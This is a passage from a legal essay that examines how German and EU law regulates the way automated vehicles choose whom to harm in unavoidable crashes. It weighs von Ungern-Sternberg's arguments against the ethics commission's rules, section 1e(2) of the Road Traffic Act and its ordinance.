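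Now suppose one of the four is a cyclist who usually rides alone. The cyclist is the lone person 70 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent of the time.

| | Random choice | Minimizing deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of being alone: risk to each person | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Unequal chances: risk to the cyclist | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unequal chances: risk to each of the others | 0.5 | 0.1 |
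| Expected deaths per accident, in both cases | 2 | 1 |

Minimizing deaths halves the death toll in both cases. In the second case, however, it leaves the cyclist worse off, so the cyclist would have good reason to prefer a random choice. So would anyone who is alone more than half the time.

The commission's condition therefore fails for the cyclist, and it may fail even when everyone gains. If the cyclist were alone 40 percent of the time and the others 20 percent each, everyone would be safer than with a random choice, but the others would gain three times as much. The words "in equal measure" seem to exclude this case, although the program would still be in everyone's interest, which is the commission's reason for the condition. Taken literally, the condition would hardly ever hold in real traffic, because some people mostly travel alone and others in buses or full cars. Lone drivers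 are already at a slight disadvantage. According to figures from Leonard Evans that von Ungern-Sternberg cites, they are 14 percent more likely to die in a collision than drivers with a passenger, whose cars are heavier.

The result also depends on what one compares the program with, which the commission did not specify. Suppose that human drivers hit one side or the other at random, and that automation prevents half of these accidents. For every such accident today, the cyclist's risk would then fall from 0.5 to 0.35, even with a program that minimizes deaths. But if cars became safe enough, even a program that always hit the cyclist in the remaining accidents would lower the cyclist's risk compared with human driving, so this comparison cannot help a legislature choose between programs.

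The example also weakens von Ungern-Sternberg's claim that group size is a matter of chance. That is usually true in a single accident, but over many accidents the rule places a heavier burden on people who tend to be alone. It still does not treat them as worth less, since it would protect the same cyclist on a ride with friends. Her verdict also does not depend on equal risks, because she relies on the state's discretion in protecting life. The commission permitted the rule only if it reduces everyone's risk equally, so the example weakens its position more than hers.

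### Whether the state would be killing

More seriously, von Ungern-Sternberg's argument fails if such a law counts as killing by the state, because her own reading of the 2006 judgment then rules out choosing the lesser evil.

In von Ungern-Sternberg's example, the pedestrian on the pavement is safe as long as the car stays on the road. If a statute requires cars to minimize deaths, the car swerves and kills the pedestrian. A private company built the car, but the law required the company to program it that way. Speed limits and safety standards are different because they do not direct a car towards anyone. The statute would go further than the Aviation Security Act in one respect, because the Act authorized the minister to give an order but did not require one.

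The commission's distinction between known and unknown victims does not settle whether cars may be programmed to minimize deaths. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane either. The six people who challenged it could show only that they flew often. The Act quite possibly lowered most people's risk of dying in an attack, but the Federal Constitutional Court still struck it down.

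The court held that the state would be using the passengers as a means if it shot down the plane, even though shooting down an empty plane would also have saved the people on the ground. This counts against the argument that the car does not use the pedestrian as a means because it would save the other four just as well if the pavement were empty.

The better distinction is that, once the law was in force, a minister would still have had to give an order about particular people on a particular plane, whereas no official decides anything later with a crash algorithm. The Federal Constitutional Court also expected nearly every such order to end in a crash that killed everyone on board, while the software usually works with uncertain forecasts. These differences make the algorithm's rule look more like a distribution of risks, as von Ungern-Sternberg says. The gap shrinks as the forecasts improve.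 If the software is almost certain that the pedestrian will die, the main remaining difference is that a machine carries out the decision.

The objection is much weaker where everyone concerned is already in danger. If a car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups, a law requiring it to hit the smaller group exposes nobody to a new danger. The commission considered an exception for this case. In her chapter, von Ungern-Sternberg similarly suggests that such choices are morally acceptable only between people already in imminent danger. A healthy person is not in such danger, so nobody may kill one for organs that would save five patients.

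The two positions are closer than they look and differ mainly over who counts as already in danger. Von Ungern-Sternberg includes road users whom the car could hit and lets the legislature set the group's limits. The commission's wording suggests a smaller group, limited to people whom the car threatens before its software chooses. A law limited to that smaller group would be easier to defend under the 2006 judgment but would save fewer lives.

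Recent writers still disagree. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in a 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, that the law should have cars save the larger number of people while keeping active interference and deliberate killing to a minimum. They think a car may swerve to save a larger group, but they would not let anyone steer a small car with one passenger into the path of a runaway car to save five pedestrians.

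Paulo and Kirchmair report that in a survey by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 81.6 percent of participants preferred to save more lives even when they could choose to treat both sides equally, while 17.9 percent chose equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, thinks they may have reversed the two figures, judging by the survey's supplementary material. If so, most participants rejected the preference that Paulo and Kirchmair present as perhaps their most important finding. This would not affect von Ungern-Sternberg's argument, since she does not derive rights from surveys.

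Hölzer wants cars to brake by default, not swerve, because sensors cannot always tell how many people are present, and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit someone it has not detected. He points to a United Nations regulation for level 3 lane-keeping systems, which allows an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe as braking and does not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path. Under that condition, the car in von Ungern-Sternberg's example could not swerve into the pedestrian, however many people that would save. But Hölzer defends braking only until cars can manage these uncertainties adequately. If forecasts were reliable, his practical case against swerving would be much weaker, while the constitutional objection would be stronger.

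## Whether the state must write the rules

Von Ungern-Sternberg and the commission both leave some criteria open, above all the number of victims. If parliament does not settle these criteria before a car goes on sale, the manufacturers will have to.

### The commission's view of the state

The commission gave the state several tasks besides approving and monitoring automated vehicles under rule 3. Public bodies were to learn from accidents, and rule 8 in the German text that the Bundesregierung sent to parliament suggests a federal office for investigating accidents of automated systems, or one for safety in automated and connected traffic. Rule 12 calls for public guidelines on using and programming automated vehicles, which an independent expert body should review. Rule 18 adds a central catalogue of traffic scenarios, from which a neutral body could develop general requirements and acceptance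 tests.

These are tasks for experts and administrators. Rule 12 does not say who should write the guidelines or whether manufacturers must follow them. The commission expected lawmakers to act on other subjects, such as liability and data protection. On dilemma situations, it mainly cautioned them to observe the judgment on hijacked planes and to avoid paternalism that prescribes "correct" ethical conduct.

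This warning seems hard to reconcile with rule 9, which forbids cars to select victims by age or sex. Perhaps the commission objected only to laws that order a particular sacrifice, such as driving off a cliff, and not to bans. But if the state doesn't legislate, an unelected manufacturer makes the decision, not the person in the car.

The commission was also wary of any law that would make people use automated cars. It thought that free people may decline a technology, and that a duty to use it would severely restrict them, including in their enjoyment of driving (*Fahrgenuss*). It even counted aggressive driving among the unreasonable decisions that belong to human autonomy, and it wanted tired drivers to remain free to start their cars even if a machine could stop them. But a tired driver can kill other people, so blocking the engine would protect them as well as the driver. The commission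 did accept that a democratic process has to weigh safety against freedom.

Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the law will very likely ban human driving at some point to eliminate human error. In her footnote on the commission's objection, she calls the lost joy of driving "a particular German concern". If she is right, people will no longer be able to avoid crash algorithms by driving themselves, so it will matter even more who writes them.

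### Von Ungern-Sternberg's case for a statute

In her 2017 chapter, von Ungern-Sternberg compares government regulation with leaving crash settings to manufacturers, owners or drivers. She starts from the state's duty to protect, which she finds in several human rights treaties and the German constitution. She admits that such duties are vague and that lawyers would have to establish them separately for each legal system. But they require at least some protection, particularly against grave violations that the state could easily prevent. Discriminatory crash algorithms seem to be such a violation, since a state that already licenses cars can refuse to license those that use them.

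She also sees advantages in state rules that hold whether or not the state has a duty to write them. A legislature is accountable to voters and can balance the interests of road users, manufacturers and insurers. Clear rules let everyone on the road know what to expect. Countries could also agree on at least some of the rules under the Vienna or Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, the treaties that coordinate their traffic laws.

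In the 2019 article, von Ungern-Sternberg asks why a statute is still necessary if human dignity already rules out choosing victims by personal features or favouring passengers. One reason she gives is that German lawyers disagree about whether people who program or use a crash algorithm commit a crime if it kills someone. Engineers presumably want to know whether they could be criminally liable before they write the code.

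Another reason is that the market gives manufacturers an incentive to protect their customers at the expense of everyone else. She had already made this point in 2017, drawing on an article by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, and added that no company or buyer has a reason to choose fair settings unless the others do the same.

As a made-up example, suppose everyone owns one car and can choose a selfish setting that lowers the owner's annual risk of death by one in a million but raises the risk to other people by three in a million in total. If everyone chooses it, each person's risk falls by one in a million because of their own car and rises by three in a million because of other people's cars, a net increase of two in a million. Anyone who switched to a fair setting alone would lose their own advantage and still face everyone else's cars on the selfish setting, so only a rule that binds everybody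 helps.

This argument works only if selfish settings cause more deaths than they prevent. When the choice is between one passenger's life and one pedestrian's, such settings only move the risk from people in cars to people on foot. Someone who rides and walks equally often neither gains nor loses, but someone who seldom rides in a car loses. In that case, the argument for a statute is fairness to people outside the car.

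Von Ungern-Sternberg is also concerned that insurers could urge customers to choose settings that keep the insurers' payouts low, even if the total damage is greater. A car might then be set to hit cheaper cars, which would burden poorer owners.

The market argument shows that competitors need common rules, but these need not come from parliament. A licensing authority or a binding technical standard could also stop companies from undercutting each other. Von Ungern-Sternberg's remaining reason supports legislation in particular. She considers a statute particularly suitable for choosing and working out the criteria, and she thinks it natural for the legislature to set them because they distribute risks to life. She concludes that legislation is called for, but does not claim that the constitution requires parliament to settle every criterion.

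### What the state must decide and what it may decide

Von Ungern-Sternberg argues in her 2017 chapter that the state must outlaw crash algorithms that target people by race, gender, age or similar features. In her view, it must also prevent cars from favouring their passengers when the choice is between one life and another. It may, but need not, require cars to minimize deaths, define zones of risk, or take account of responsibility for the accident.

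By 2019 she thought that human dignity binds manufacturers even without a statute, so a statute would only make the existing ban on using personal features clearer and easier to enforce. It would still be useful, because an authority can check a licensing condition before the car is sold, whereas a court would usually hear about a violation of dignity only after someone had died.

A state could fulfil all the duties on her list without deciding whether a car should hit one pedestrian or four, which would leave the decision to the manufacturer. This would be a poor result by her own reasons for regulation, because road users could not predict what cars would do and could not vote the decision-makers out. She seems to accept it in order to leave the legislature wide discretion.

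Even after choosing its criteria, a legislature would have more to decide. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50 percent risk of a serious injury, such as brain damage, is worse than a 10 percent risk of death. If the software multiplies each probability by a weight for the harm, the risk of death is worse only if a death counts more than five times as much as brain damage, and someone has to choose those weights. Giving life absolute priority would avoid that choice, but the car would then have to expose one person to near-certain brain damage to spare another a 1 percent risk of death, which few people would want.

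She also asks whether a car may accept a minor injury to save a unique cultural site, which rule 7 forbids. Von Ungern-Sternberg would let the rules weigh proportionality in this way if criminal law, the law of damages or human rights law also does. She therefore wants the rules to grade risks by severity and to define when two risks count as equal, as with the different risks men and women face. She thinks these questions show why a democratic body should decide. They also show how hard that would be, since few members of parliament will have a view on how many brain injuries are as bad as one death.

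### The Road Traffic Act since 2021

In its action plan of August 2017, soon after the commission reported, the German government announced a legal framework that would make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding. It named three: cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people should always come before preventing damage to property, and no one should classify people by personal features.

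The list omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved parties, although the government mentioned both in its summary of the report in the same document. The government promised only to continue studying and discussing dilemma situations, and to prepare for a public institution to accompany this work. So it had set aside the question of victim numbers before anyone drafted the statute.

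Parliament had already allowed level 3 cars in 2017. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill for the next step, was meant to take driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, at first in defined areas. The resulting Act came into force in July 2021. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act now requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that

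- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests if it cannot avoid harming one or the other, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority";
- provides for no "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" if it cannot avoid harm to one human life or another.

The details are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating these vehicles. The car must detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects, predict their movements, weigh the risks to all legal interests and choose a suitable manoeuvre. It must avoid collisions if it can do so by emergency braking or by swerving without endangering anyone.

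| Question | Commission, rules 7–9 | Von Ungern-Sternberg | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or property | People first | Life, then health, then property, with possible exceptions for minor injuries | Importance of the interests counts; human life has the highest priority |
| Personal features | Strictly forbidden | The state must forbid them as a way of choosing victims | Forbidden as a weighting when lives are at stake |
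| Passengers | No separate rule | The state must prevent any preference when lives are at stake | Protection of others must not rank below that of passengers |
| Number of victims | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | The state may require cars to minimize deaths | No express rule |
| People outside traffic | Those who create the risks must not sacrifice uninvolved parties | The state may define zones of risk | No express ban on sacrificing them |
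| Responsibility for the accident | No rule | The state may take it into account | No express rule |

The statute is looser on property than rule 7 and the action plan. It gives human life the highest priority but does not explicitly rank every injury above all property damage. A lawyer could therefore argue that a car may risk bruising someone to save a unique monument, the kind of exception von Ungern-Sternberg had in mind.

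The ban on personal features in section 1e(2) is also narrower than the commission's, because it applies only to unavoidable accidents in which lives are at stake, while Rule 9 applies to all unavoidable accidents. The word "weighting" also leaves some room for the injury forecasts by age and sex that von Ungern-Sternberg allows. But if such a forecast decides who gets hit, a court may well treat it as a weighting.

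The ordinance's provision on passengers comes close to what von Ungern-Sternberg wanted. Lawyers have nicknamed it the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. However, it forbids only a preference for passengers. In her example of the lorry in the wrong lane, a car that always spares the passer-by would comply, and so would one that decides at random. Her principle of equal lives would exclude a fixed preference for the passer-by if the only justification were that the passenger was in the car.

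The ordinance gives uninvolved parties less protection than rule 9 does. It lists "uninvolved third parties" separately from other road users, which suggests that a pedestrian on the pavement counts as a road user. This classification makes little difference, because the provisions on collisions give both groups the same protection.

### What manufacturers still decide

The law does not settle von Ungern-Sternberg's example of four pedestrians on the road and one on the pavement. The ordinance does not oblige the car to swerve, because that would endanger the person on the pavement, but it is less clear whether the car is allowed to. A manufacturer could argue that section 1e(2) requires the system to reduce harm, that four deaths are more harm than one, and that the statute forbids only weighting by personal characteristics.

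This would be a lot to read into a general phrase about reducing harm, which could also cover measures such as better brakes. The government knew that the commission had disagreed about sacrificing one person for several, and if parliament had wanted to allow cars to steer into bystanders, it would probably have said so. Still, the phrase does not rule this out, so one manufacturer might program its cars to swerve while another programs them to brake in their lane, and both might consider their programs lawful.

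The Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt) would have to deal with this. Under the ordinance of the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, it grants the operating permit, and manufacturers must declare that their vehicles meet the requirements, including those on weighing risks. Manufacturers must also give the authority access to software and algorithms on request. The authority must withdraw a permit if the vehicles no longer comply with section 1e(2). These powers put much of rule 3 into practice.

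But the authority could end up settling the number of victims through its permits. That would be neither the public decision von Ungern-Sternberg wants nor the open process in rule 12. The authority also falls under the transport ministry, so it is hardly the independent body the commission had in mind.

Criminal liability also remains a problem. Section 1e(2) does not specify how programmers should weigh the number of lives at stake, so they have no such rule to rely on in court. An engineer whose car kills one person to save four could cite only the general duty to reduce harm, while one whose car brakes and kills four would at least have followed the ordinance's preference for manoeuvres that endanger nobody else.

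Parliament's restraint has some justification. The Federal Constitutional Court might strike down a law that ordered the car onto the pavement. Rule 8 also recommends gathering experience first, and there has been little to gather. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a study by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, neither level 3 nor level 4 systems had reached German roads in significant numbers by May 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced early that year that they would drop their level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand.

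Waiting is harder to justify once many such cars are on the road, because the programs will already be in them. Section 1e(2) doesn't give manufacturers an answer. Paulo and Kirchmair's rule for saving the larger group would, and so would Hölzer's default of braking, which is closer to the present ordinance.

Section 1e(2) also covers less than von Ungern-Sternberg's definition of an autonomous car, which begins at level 3. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German provisions on autonomous driving concern level 4, while separate sections govern level 3. A level 3 car can face the same choice if an accident happens before the driver has taken over. The United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems, which Hölzer cites, partly fills this gap.

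### European rules and the changes of 2026

Von Ungern-Sternberg had hoped for agreement under the road traffic conventions, but the European Union has since adopted its own common rules. In September 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission declined to give a concrete solution to every dilemma and wanted the public involved in finding solutions. In August 2022, the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. The regulation forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. It also forbids giving people outside the vehicle lower priority than those inside.

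The regulation also requires vehicles to minimize risks to occupants and other road users, but does not specify whether a car may endanger one person to save several. Under another provision, manufacturers should take account of road users' vulnerability. This is easy to apply to a cyclist facing a lorry, but harder with an old and a young pedestrian, because the older one's greater vulnerability comes from age, a personal characteristic. The European rules therefore also leave von Ungern-Sternberg's question about forecasts open.

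A European type approval is valid throughout the Union, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that level 4 vehicles could get one only for small series of up to 1,500. According to studies and companies, the biggest obstacle to a wider launch was the lack of internationally harmonized law and technical standards, because manufacturers cannot sell enough cars in Germany alone. This is an economic argument for the international rules that von Ungern-Sternberg calls for, although the companies' complaint is about far more than fatal choices.

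Germany amended its Road Traffic Act again in 2026. According to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), the Bundestag passed the amendment on 26 March, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, consented on 8 May. For automated driving, the government's bill was meant to align the terminology with international usage by replacing "highly or fully automated" with "automated". The ordinance on autonomous vehicles, last amended on 12 May 2026, still requires cars to weigh risks according to section 1e(2) and still forbids ranking the protection of others below that of passengers.
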